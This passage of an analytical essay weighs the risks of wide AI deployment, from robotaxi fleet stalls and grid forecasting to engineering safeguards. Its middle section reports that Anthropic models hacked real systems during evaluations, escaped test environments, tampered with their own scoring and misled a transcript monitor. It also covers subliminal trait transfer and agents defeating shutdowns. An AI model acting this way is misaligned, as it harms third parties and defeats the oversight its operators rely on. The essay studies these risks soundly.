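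That storm also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model contributed to a loss of supply. The Kentucky commission may have been right to leave the low forecasts off its list of causes, because broken power stations explain the shortage well enough. In a less clear case, an official inquiry could record a poor forecast only as a shortage of reserves, unless investigators asked which software had produced the forecast. Accounts like those of Xinhua and Seetao cover installations, not faults, so they don't show whether this has already happened in China.

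People in the Chinese industry see the danger. Lyu Tingyan, a senior manager at the hydropower company China Three Gorges, told Xinhua that the consequences could be severe if someone attacked these systems or fed them false data. Guo Jianbo of the Chinese Academy of Engineering suggested checking the AI's strategies on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the grid. This would catch a strategy that overloads a line, but it would help much less against false data if the simulation used the same sensors as the model.

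### Factories and mines

In 2023 an industrial robot crushed a robotics company employee to death after failing to distinguish him from a box of vegetables. The engineering consultancy Exponent (2026) lists the death as an example of AI failure, under perception and sensing errors. It describes the robot only as "sensor-equipped", which could mean a learned model or a simple detector with fixed rules. In either case, a functional safety engineer would ask why the robot could move at all with a person within reach, since stopping for people should not have depended on the robot's ordinary task of recognising boxes.

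The same uncertainty affects factory accidents in general. An accident report lists the machine and the injury, but it may not record whether the software learned its behaviour from data, and few inspectors could tell by looking. If a learned controller forces a kiln into an emergency stop, there may be no public record because nobody was hurt.

Removing people from dangerous places, as driverless mining trucks do, should be among the largest benefits, but counting deaths per worker can hide it. Suppose a mine employs 100 drivers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying at work in a given year, so it expects one death in ten years. It replaces them with driverless trucks and ten mechanics, whose work is twice as dangerous as driving was. Deaths per worker double, but the mine now expects one death in fifty years. The mine's figures could also overstate the improvement if it passes the dangerous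 repairs to a contractor and leaves out the contractor's accidents. A fair comparison would count every death at the site, per tonne of ore, before and after the change.

### Waymo's stalled cars in San Francisco

The closest observed example of a whole fleet in trouble at once comes from transport. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. Waymo later told the state regulator that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area that day and that they had 1,593 stalls of more than two minutes, according to a filing by the city's transport agency (SFMTA), *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

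Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In uncertain cases, a car could send a request for a remote worker to confirm that its choice was safe. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small. With so many lights out, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waited in the road for a reply.

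A hypothetical example shows how abruptly this happens. Suppose remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually receive five. If a blackout raises the rate to fifteen, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and a new request takes fifteen minutes to answer, even though the cars drive as well as they did before the blackout.

The jam then grew as robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo, which told a hearing that the surge had slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

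At a conference with the regulator in January, Waymo said its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The fire department recorded three, and in one of them an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA also identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the Saturday before. It cautions that the outage would have caused gridlock anyway, and that most of that day's extra emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. About 96% of the stalled cars moved off without anyone having to fetch them, but up to 64 retrievals were needed.

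Waymo has changed the arrangement that failed and can now tell its whole fleet about a regional outage. Cars at dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", its director of product management told ABC7 News (*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This should prevent another queue of requests for remote assistance, and the new design is probably better. But it removes a human check when junctions are most confusing, and its safety depends on the outage message being right. A false warning, which would once have had no effect, could now change how every car drives.

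There had been a warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers handling an emergency had to call the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. People can therefore be falsely reassured when a backup works for a small fleet in a small emergency, because it may fail at the larger scale that rapid adoption brings.

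A second fleet stopped three months later, apparently for a different reason. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stalled on the roads of Wuhan, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). One passenger's 20-minute journey took nearly two hours, much of it spent stuck on an elevated ring road. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that the driving software was not at fault. Baidu had not explained the outage when Wang wrote.

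China then suspended new permits for autonomous cars and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors, Pony AI and WeRide, so robotaxi firms now have the incentive that Ding and Li found in nuclear power, where one company's accident hurts all the others. The suspension also shows that a government that puts adoption first can still stop it when a failure is visible enough.

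### What incident databases miss

Few failures are as visible as a hundred taxis in the road. Whether the rest leave a record depends on who has to report them:

| Record | Who contributes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| FDA adverse-event database (MAUDE) | Manufacturers must report; health professionals may | Errors that nobody connects with the device |
| European field safety notices | Manufacturers, when they take corrective action | Faults that lead to no action |
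| FDA recall records | Manufacturers and the FDA | Software updates that nobody labels a recall |
| Robotaxi reports to California's regulator | Companies with permits | The public and the city cannot see details that companies claim are confidential |
| General AI incident trackers | Mostly journalists, through published stories | Failures that make no news |

Even the safety records for medical devices, which have the strictest rules, are incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for their 903 devices and found nothing on 826 of them. Manufacturers had recalled 22 of those 826, about half of the 43 recalled devices. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but a hospital looking for problems with its own device would have the same difficulty finding them.

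San Francisco's experience shows how records can be incomplete in an emergency. SFMTA says its count of blocked buses and trams is far too low because staff were busy getting services running. Waymo has precise data on when and where each car stopped but claims confidentiality, so the city can't see how long the stoppages lasted or whether they were near a fire station.

General trackers cover a wider range of incidents in less detail. The OECD's entry *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan* (2026) includes an AI-written summary. Exponent reports that MIT's AI Incident Tracker has passed 1,200 incidents, but these range from dangerous medical advice by chatbots to social media scams. The total can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many systems were running or for how long. If it doubled in a year, the cause could be more dangerous AI, wider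 use of AI, or more press coverage.

Even perfect records showing no mass failure of hospital AI would be weak evidence about rare events. Take 800 hospitals that have run the same model since February 2025. Their combined experience of well over 1,000 hospital-years is good evidence about faults that affect one hospital at a time. But for a trigger that would affect all of them together, there has been only one trial, lasting 22 months. By the same reasoning that set the number of tests for a safety trip, 22 months without an event rules out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur more than about 1.6 times a year. Lowering that limit would take more time or deliberate testing, because adding another 800 hospitals would not lengthen the trial.

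If half of all mass failures go unrecorded, the limit rises to about 3.3 a year. Half is probably too high for stoppages, which would be hard to hide on that scale. It is too low for a shared error in diagnosis, which could affect every hospital and look like bad luck in each.

### What slower adoption would cost

The benefits of some learned models are steady and easier to measure, and delaying their use also harms people. If a national programme screened a million women a year and got MASAI's results, AI would find about 1,400 more cancers a year. If a faulty update then cut the programme's sensitivity by 20 percentage points for a month before anyone noticed, screening would miss about 130 cancers that it would otherwise have found. The fault would have to recur almost every month to cancel the gain. Some of the extra 1,400 cancers may not have needed treatment, but even if only a third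 of them mattered, the gain would be much larger than the loss from one such fault a year. Radiologists could also reread the mammograms, which would still be on file.

Breast screening can tolerate a shared failure because there is time to correct it and the harm grows only in proportion to the number of women affected, since one missed cancer does not make another worse. Failures can compound in traffic and on power grids. Stalled cars block each other and ambulances, and power stations that trip together can black out a region. For those uses, a long run of good average results is weaker evidence of whether adoption was worth it.

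DeepSeek's case differs from the others because no one has measured the benefit. It could be close to zero, or it could be large, especially in hospitals that are short of specialists, in which case a slower rollout would have led to more deaths. A hospital group could test whether the model helps doctors reach the right diagnosis by installing it at half its sites, chosen at random, and at the rest six months later, and comparing the two halves in the meantime. This would be much faster than MASAI, which took almost five years from its first patient to its final result. Few hospitals would wait that long for software that changes every few months.

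## Does wide deployment lower the risk of frontier misalignment?

The sepsis model and the stalled robotaxis did the jobs their developers gave them, but did them badly. Claim (b) is that wide deployment makes a capable model less likely to pursue something other than the job its developers gave it.

The simplest argument that wide deployment lowers the risk is that it diverts resources from frontier models. An engineer who spends a year fitting a model to the Wu River is not spending that year on a larger general model. The river model also does a narrow job that people can test. It may forecast badly, but it cannot deceive its operators or copy itself to another server. If most of a country's AI systems were like this, few would be able to escape.

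### The normal-technology argument

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes the best-known argument that society will have time to learn from experience with AI. It describes three stages, each with its own limits on speed: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and adoption, when organisations change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, because owners first had to rebuild them around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because developers could put them on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. If AI follows this pattern, a laboratory breakthrough will reach a cement works years later, after engineers and inspectors have seen many smaller failures.

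Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from many alignment researchers on where to stop a dangerous system. They argue that growing capability can give a system power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and that this power can lead to a loss of control. Alignment research tries to make powerful systems safe, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining so much power. In September 2025 they restated the argument for critics in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter renamed after their essay. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so society has many chances to intervene after a model exists, and that controlling AI without aligning it did not seem particularly hard.

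This supports claim (b) less than it seems to. If the risk arises at deployment, a government that deploys faster faces it sooner. The argument depends on firms being slow and careful, but adoption targets are meant to speed them up. A programme that lets models set the gas valves in thousands of furnaces also gives those models power, which Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent. Their reasoning favours diffusion only as fast as institutions can learn, which may be much slower than a national plan requires.

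People disagree even about how fast AI is being adopted. Some 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this ignores how much people use the software, and that a computer cost far more to try. They point out in their newsletter that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also cite a survey in which 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. These figures are now old, and DeepSeek spread through Chinese hospitals much faster. Access can also matter before many doctors use a model, because a hospital that connects one to its prescribing system gives it a way to do harm on the first day.

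The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis, including slow diffusion and the idea that control without alignment is enough. Much of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors by doing AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to one such critic that better technical design would not remove obstacles outside the laboratory. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) again argued that the framework holds unless some discontinuity of this kind occurs.

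In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give alignment a clearer place, as one part of a broad set of defences. They want resilience, the most neglected part, to become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but conclude that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced in a test. If that changes, a country that expected to have years to learn could have only months.

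### Does adoption starve frontier research or pay for it?

In the short run, deployment competes with frontier research for chips. Over several years, revenue can reverse this. Suppose a developer delays its next large model by moving 4,000 of its 10,000 training chips to serving factories. If the factories pay enough for 2,000 new chips a year and the developer uses them all for training, it will have 10,000 training chips again after two years and 12,000 after three, so it can then train a larger model than the one it delayed.

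Customers can also supply data. Sheehan counts 33 mentions of data in China's September 2025 energy plan, which treats better sharing of energy data as a core task. Kiln temperatures would probably do little to improve a general model's reasoning. Records of engineers diagnosing faults, or of agents completing long jobs, could be much more useful to a frontier developer.

Chinese investment showed little sign of this cycle in 2025. Sheehan reports that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024, while companies elsewhere received around $100 billion between January and early September 2025. Local governments were also short of cash to subsidise projects. Funding may have improved since. At Davos in January 2026, Dowson Tong of Tencent said that two of the year's biggest listings on the Hong Kong stock exchange were of AI model companies,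 according to the transcript in Geopolitechs. People who buy those shares are paying partly for future models, and sales of current models help persuade them to invest.

### The dispute over Beijing's aims

Johnson, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, thinks the Chinese government wants AI adoption and frontier research to reinforce each other. Johnson traces the aim to the 2017 national AI plan, which listed "general" AI models and theory among its research goals. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to explore AI's uncharted frontiers. In 2020 the Beijing city government and national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. By June 2025 the industry ministry was directing its units to plan general models and industry models together.

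Johnson and Rinehart emphasize different parts of the Politburo's April 2025 session on AI. Johnson stresses Xi's call to seize the advantage in AI and his demand for advances in basic theory, while Rinehart stresses the call for an "application-oriented approach" in the state broadcaster's headline. The official account contains both themes. Rinehart, citing the newsletter ChinaTalk, adds that most delegates at the 2024 session of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal.

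The evidence is also harder to interpret because the Chinese term that Johnson translates as AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, or models with many uses. Johnson cites a 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia with the term in its title. It drew more than 120 enterprises, and the organisers launched a centre for combining general AI with industry at the same time, which fits "general-purpose AI" better. The Beijing institute does fit "AGI". Johnson therefore has good evidence that China supports some AGI research, but weaker evidence that it is pursuing AGI through AI Plus. Johnson also quotes a prediction by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is a certainty, but this shows a company's ambition and not necessarily the state's.

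The main evidence against Johnson's reading is that the plan itself emphasizes applications, which Sheehan takes as a sign of the Party's priorities. Neither writer has the figures needed to settle the question, such as how many chips state-backed groups use to train their largest models.

A shortage of chips may limit Chinese frontier work whatever Beijing wants. Zhang Yutong, the president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, told the Davos panel that the company had used 1% of the resources of leading laboratories to build comparable models, because it had never had "the luxury to just scale up the compute". If China favours applications partly because it lacks chips, dropping AI Plus would not produce much larger Chinese models. Since the policy does not slow American development either, frontier risk would be about the same with or without it. The shortage could also speed up frontier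 development, because it led Moonshot to work on more efficient training methods, and a laboratory with far more chips can copy any that Moonshot publishes.

So the resource argument for claim (b) is weak for a country that is behind. It would be stronger for a country at the frontier that moved its best researchers and chips into applications, as long as its competitors did not take the lead.

### One tendency in every installation

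Wide deployment would affect how far the harm from a misaligned model could spread, even if it left frontier research unchanged. Suppose a developer trains a general model that tends to work around obstacles when it should stop and ask, and a supplier builds agents on it to run milk dryers. Like the kiln models' weakness to power dips, the tendency survives local training, because the plants' records include no blocked tasks. The supplier then sends every plant a new energy target. On a humid day, no dryer can meet the target within its temperature limits, so a thousand agents face the same impossible task on the same afternoon and may all try to work around the limits. Misalignment could therefore cause failures at many plants at once, as bad updates and storms can.

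An agent that treats safeguards as obstacles is worse than a faulty controller in one important respect, because it looks for ways past them. In the earlier example, 1,000 dryers overheated with their alarms suppressed, and the shutdown system failed once in a hundred times, which led to ten accidents. If the agents also found a way to disable the shutdown at 50 plants, there would be about 60. The one-in-a-hundred failure rate accounts for wear and maintenance errors, but not for an agent trying to get past the shutdown. A shutdown with its own thermometer and no data connection would remain out of the agents' reach.

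A flaw in training can produce a general tendency of this kind. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the company, the American developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with the scoring of its own work, none of which was the cheat it had learned. In spring 2026, Anthropic also froze changes to its ordinary training tasks for about a month and flagged over 10% of them for problems such as opportunities to cheat or broken instructions.

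Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that look harmless. For *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a language model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Asked for its favourite animal, this second model answered "owl" more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

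They repeated the experiment with a teacher that had been trained to write insecure code and, as a result, gave harmful answers on many subjects. This time they also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The student gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for students of harmless teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If two models start from the same parameters, a small training step on the teacher's outputs, on any subject, tends to move the student towards the teacher. Someone checking the numbers would find nothing wrong, because the pattern in them affects only a model with the same starting point.

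This matters for a country with a few popular base models, where suppliers are likely to use one adapted copy to write training material for another. A medical software company could generate practice notes with its version of DeepSeek's R1, remove all the bad advice, and still pass on a tendency to a second product built on R1. The risk is much lower for a small kiln model with a different design. The experiments used artificial traits and chat questions, so they do not show that a tendency would last through several rounds of industrial training or change how a machine runs.

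The harm from a misaligned tendency also depends on which systems the model can access. In August 2026 Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents read from and control laboratory and factory equipment. The standard works with any device that has a programmable interface, and with other companies' models. Connecting equipment used to take specialists weeks or months, and Anthropic says the standard cuts this to hours or minutes. That work was one of the frictions that slowed adoption, and the normal-technology argument relies on such frictions.

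The first results are useful but limited. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent wrote a controller that restores a laser's exact frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude treated errors as software bugs until researchers explained that foam in a sample was causing them. The standard gives the agent a description of the safety limits the device will enforce, but a limit in the software that connects the agent to the device is weaker protection than a separate trip that shuts the device down. An agent can also write a fixed script to carry out a task, which may be safer than having the model decide each step because engineers can inspect the script line by line. Anthropic is still developing safety evaluations with its partners and has reported no accidents.

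### Models that entered real systems in 2026

The best evidence of how capable models behave when a task goes wrong comes from cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case and published a long assessment of the models' behaviour in September.

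In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but an outside testing partner had left the connection open by mistake. The models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours per run, without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products.

| Model | What it did | How its written reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software library; used a login leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security company's database | Part of a simulation |
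| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then stopped | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised the target as real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records | A real company that was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Machines that belonged to the exercise |

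In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of a simulation. By September, it considered this explanation too generous. Only two of the four models described their surroundings as simulated, and Mythos 5 did so despite strong evidence that they were real. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but barely changed its behavior, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model did stop by itself, but when Anthropic re-ran it from the same point, it stopped only about one time in eighteen.

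Anthropic identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the exercise. This behavior is well short of trying to escape human control, but it still fits the definition of frontier misalignment because highly capable models pursued a task by means their developers did not intend and damaged real systems.

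The company then built a simulated exercise with no legitimate solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. These rates are not estimates for normal use, because the testing software actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took the severe actions only when, in their reasoning, they correctly treated the situation as fake in some way.

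None of this happened in a factory or hospital. The models had instructions to attack something, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely without them. The assessment therefore does not show how often an industrial agent would ignore a limit. In a further test, the models were given ordinary programming and data tasks that were impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60% of runs, so the tendency was not confined to hacking, while Mythos 5.1 never tried. Some of the test conditions could arise in industry. Impossible tasks, for example, are common in plants, where a production target can easily conflict with a temperature limit.

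Simulators are another possible link. Anthropic suspects that its models tend to conclude that a situation is simulated because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Engineers are also likely to train industrial agents on simulated plants, to avoid having untrained agents practise on real furnaces. An agent that learned in simulation that a burnt batch has no consequences might act as if the same were true in a real plant. No one has reported this happening, but it would be worth testing for.

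The incidents also exposed a weakness in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses another Claude model to review transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software library case. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's written reasoning from the transcripts, the rate rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to treat the targets as fake. The safeguard relied on information from the system it was supposed to guard, a problem that a safety engineer would recognise.

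The incidents are mixed evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis. They caused harm during testing, before any customer was involved, so risk does not arise only at deployment. But the harm required an open internet connection, and restricting such connections is the kind of external limit that Narayanan and Kapoor want people to maintain. A case at OpenAI is harder to reconcile with their thesis because, according to Anthropic, OpenAI's models escaped a properly sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

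Anthropic's response supports the idea that organisations learn from experience. The company added real-time monitoring and new tests, and its later models behaved better. However, its account of training Mythos 5 shows that the wish to please customers can work against safety. It trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when a task was legitimately blocked. Employees found the version without these exercises much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving the exercises out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. This is one decision at one company, but a factory manager choosing between an agent that often stops to ask and one that gets on with the job would be under similar pressure.

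Experience also helps only if tests reveal what a model will do in use. Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good test results less reassuring. A hospital cannot easily avoid this problem by running its own tests, because the model may recognize those as tests too.

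### Systems that nobody can afford to switch off

People could lose control of AI without any system trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies and governments have served people's interests partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, people lose some of the influence they had because they were needed. Each step can be sensible, and a firm or country that refuses to take it may lose out to one that does.

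A hypothetical hospital can treat 100 patients a day when its staff plan the schedule by hand, and 115 with scheduling software. In the first year, switching the software off would mean treating 15 fewer patients a day. Over the next five years, the experienced planners leave and the hospital does not replace them, so without the software it could treat only 70. Switching it off would then mean treating 45 fewer patients a day. This dependence can grow without anyone deciding to make the software permanent, and even if the software never malfunctions.

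If engineers discover that a model has a dangerous tendency, every hospital that depends on software built on that model has a strong reason to keep using it while the engineers look for a repair. This dependence lengthens the time that a misaligned model stays in use, although it does not make a model more likely to be misaligned.

Governments can regulate a technology even when people depend on it. No modern country could switch off its electricity for a month, yet governments regulate power companies and replace old stations. AI could be harder to regulate than electricity because officials may also rely on AI for advice on regulating it. A ministry that relied on a model to analyse accidents would have trouble judging that model without outside help.

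Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work. If they are right, adoption will increase the number of people who know how to supervise these systems, provided employers pay for the supervision. The State Grid dispatchers who accept over 90% of a model's recommendations could be an early example of this work, or they could be approving recommendations as a formality.

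Well-aligned AI might also help people notice the problem and act on it. An honest model could warn the hospital that it was losing its planners. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would still apply if the hospital understood the warning but could not act on it without falling behind competitors that did not. However, their argument is a chain of plausible steps, and they do not measure how fast people would lose influence or whether the loss would become irreversible. China suspended new robotaxi permits after the Wuhan outage, but this was easy to do because passengers could take ordinary taxis.

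### Replacing, adding or multiplying

Invented numbers can help separate the ways the two risks might be related. Suppose a country without a diffusion programme faces a 4% chance per decade of serious harm from a misaligned frontier system, and a 2% chance of a mass failure among its deployed systems.

If one risk replaces the other, the programme might cut the first figure to 1% and raise the second to 6%. That would require deployment to slow frontier research worldwide or keep frontier systems away from anything important in the country. A country short of chips has little influence over research elsewhere. It could still choose narrow models for its plants and refuse to connect general agents to them, but China's manufacturing plan promotes both general-purpose models and agents.

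If the risks are independent, the chance of harm from a frontier system stays at 4% while the chance of mass failure rises to 6%. This is roughly what to expect from specialised models that share no ancestry or connections with frontier systems.

If the risks of deployment and misalignment multiply each other, wider deployment increases the damage that a misaligned model can do. Suppose a programme increases the number of plants that one general agent controls from 50 to 1,000, and dependence on the agent doubles the time it takes to switch it off. Twenty times as many plants are then exposed for twice as long. If the damage is proportional to both, it is forty times as large, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned than before. On a power grid, the damage could grow more than proportionally.

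The effect of deployment on the risk from frontier misalignment may differ between installations in the same country. A forecasting model that only advises a dam's operators adds little risk beyond its own errors. A general agent multiplies the risk from misalignment if it runs a hospital's schedules, writes its own status reports and has replaced the people who could take over.

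## Which engineering measures and rules limit correlated failure?

Conventional automation can also fail at many sites at once, so engineers already know most of the measures that limit correlated failure. No single measure prevents every kind of correlated failure, and some of the best protections against accidents don't prevent many sites from stopping at once.

### Shutdown systems and run-time monitors

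The most basic protection is a separate shutdown system without a learned model, such as the dryer's gas trip. It works whether the failure comes from a bad update, unfamiliar weather or an attack on the model. Many plants already have one, so they mainly need to test it regularly and accept an occasional needless stop. It does not protect production, because it works by stopping the plant. It is also less separate if the plant puts it on the network that the AI supplier uses for updates, because an intruder on that network may then reach both the trip and the model.

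A *run-time monitor* can often keep the plant running. The learned model normally controls the equipment, while the monitor, a small program with fixed rules, checks that conditions stay within a safe range. When conditions are about to leave that range, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup controller. Engineers have to verify that the backup keeps the plant safe starting from any condition in which it might take over. The main advantage of this arrangement is that they do not have to verify the learned model.

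Suppose a learned model controls the valve that lets gas into a pressure vessel, and the pressure must not exceed 10 bar. With the valve fully open, the pressure rises by at most 0.1 bar a second. The monitor reads its own gauge once a second, the gauge can be wrong by 0.1 bar, and the backup controller needs five seconds to close the valve. The monitor has to act early enough to allow for all of this:

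switching pressure = limit − fastest rise × (time between readings + closing time) − gauge error

switching pressure = 10 − 0.1 × (1 + 5) − 0.1 = 9.3 bar

If the backup controller takes over as soon as the gauge reads 9.3 bar, the pressure peaks at no more than 10 bar, whatever commands the model sends. The backup then holds the vessel at a cautious 7 bar, and production continues at perhaps 90% of its usual rate. If a thousand plants use the same faulty model, they lose about a tenth of their output instead of all of it.

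The monitor reduces performance somewhat even when nothing is wrong, because the model cannot use the range between 9.3 and 10 bar. It also depends on the engineers' figures being correct. If a change in the supply line lets the pressure rise by 0.2 bar a second, the peak could reach 10.6 bar, and the plant would need a separate relief valve. A monitor that checks only pressure will not detect when the model is spoiling the product. If every site buys the same monitor, a bug in it becomes a new common cause of failure.

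Simultaneous handovers can also disturb a power grid, as they did when the Virginia data centres switched to backup power. If a thousand plants each cut demand by 0.2 megawatts when the backup takes over, the grid loses 200 megawatts of demand at once. Plants should not delay a safety handover, but they can stagger their return to normal control. The grid operator should know their settings in advance.

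Sharma and Pursiainen would accept full automation for tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing a grid within milliseconds, if the design and safeguards make it safe. For restoring service after a failure, they want a person to approve high-consequence steps before the system carries them out.

### Staged updates with rollback

How well a staged update protects against a bad release depends on the size and length of its first stage, when only a few sites receive the new version. Suppose a faulty version stops a site on 1% of days. A supplier that tries it at 20 sites for a week has a 76% chance of seeing at least one stoppage. With 100 sites and three days, the chance is 95%. A good first group also includes sites with different climates, raw materials and machine ages, so that rarer faults are more likely to appear.

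The supplier can also run the new version at every site without letting it control anything, and compare its choices with those of the current version. This takes extra computing power but can reveal differences before they affect operations.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. In the CrowdStrike outage, many crashed computers could not download the fix, so a plant should store the old version on site and be able to load it without a network. But rollback is dangerous if the update closed a security hole that attackers are using. Suppliers can reduce this risk by sending security fixes separately from changes to the model's behaviour, so that urgent fixes go out quickly while other changes wait. This slows improvement and adds the work of supporting several versions at once.

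### Models of different origin

A model from another developer can catch only some of the errors in one model's output, because models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. Using several models across a fleet also limits how many sites one fault can affect.

In the earlier example, 1,000 sites share a fault that stops them all about once in 10,000 days, and ten crews make the repairs. Because sites have to queue for repair, 50,500 site-days are lost each time. If half the sites used a different model, with its own independent fault at the same rate, each fault would stop 500 sites and the loss would be 12,750 site-days, or 25,500 for both faults. The same number of sites would fail over the period, but the total loss would be about half as large because the queues would be shorter.

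The split can be worthwhile even if the alternative model fails more often. The 1,000 sites also have about 9,000 ordinary one-day failures in 10,000 days. With these included, splitting the fleet reduces the total loss unless the alternative fails more than about 2.4 times as often as the original. This assumes the two models' faults are unrelated, so the benefit disappears if both fail in the same storm.

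An individual plant has some reason to choose the less common model, since it would avoid the longest queue. But it rarely knows what other plants have installed, and the popular product is often cheaper and has a longer track record. A hospital group or grid company that owns many sites can split its fleet between two models, but it then needs two contracts and two sets of training.

Buyers also need to know whether two products really have different origins. The American Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The guidance recommends that operators require suppliers to explain how their products use AI, where the models come from and where they run. It also recommends obtaining a software bill of materials, which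 lists a product's components. This list may name the base model but would not necessarily reveal that a developer trained one model on another's outputs.

### Local and manual operation

A model that runs on the plant's own computers can keep working when the supplier's cloud or the internet connection fails. CISA advises operators to ask whether a product can run this way, and to keep the ability to switch off its AI features. It also prefers arrangements that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system permanent access to the plant. A local model may still need an online licence check or a remote login service, so a good test is to disconnect the internet for a day.

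Running a model locally requires hardware and skilled staff, and updates arrive more slowly. A local copy also retains any weakness in the model, as with the private copies of DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals. Small operators have the most difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), a 100-day American project, is developing advice for small and rural utilities and other essential services that cannot afford strong cyber defences. Its initial ideas include disconnecting equipment that an operator cannot protect and practising a "Day Without Internet".

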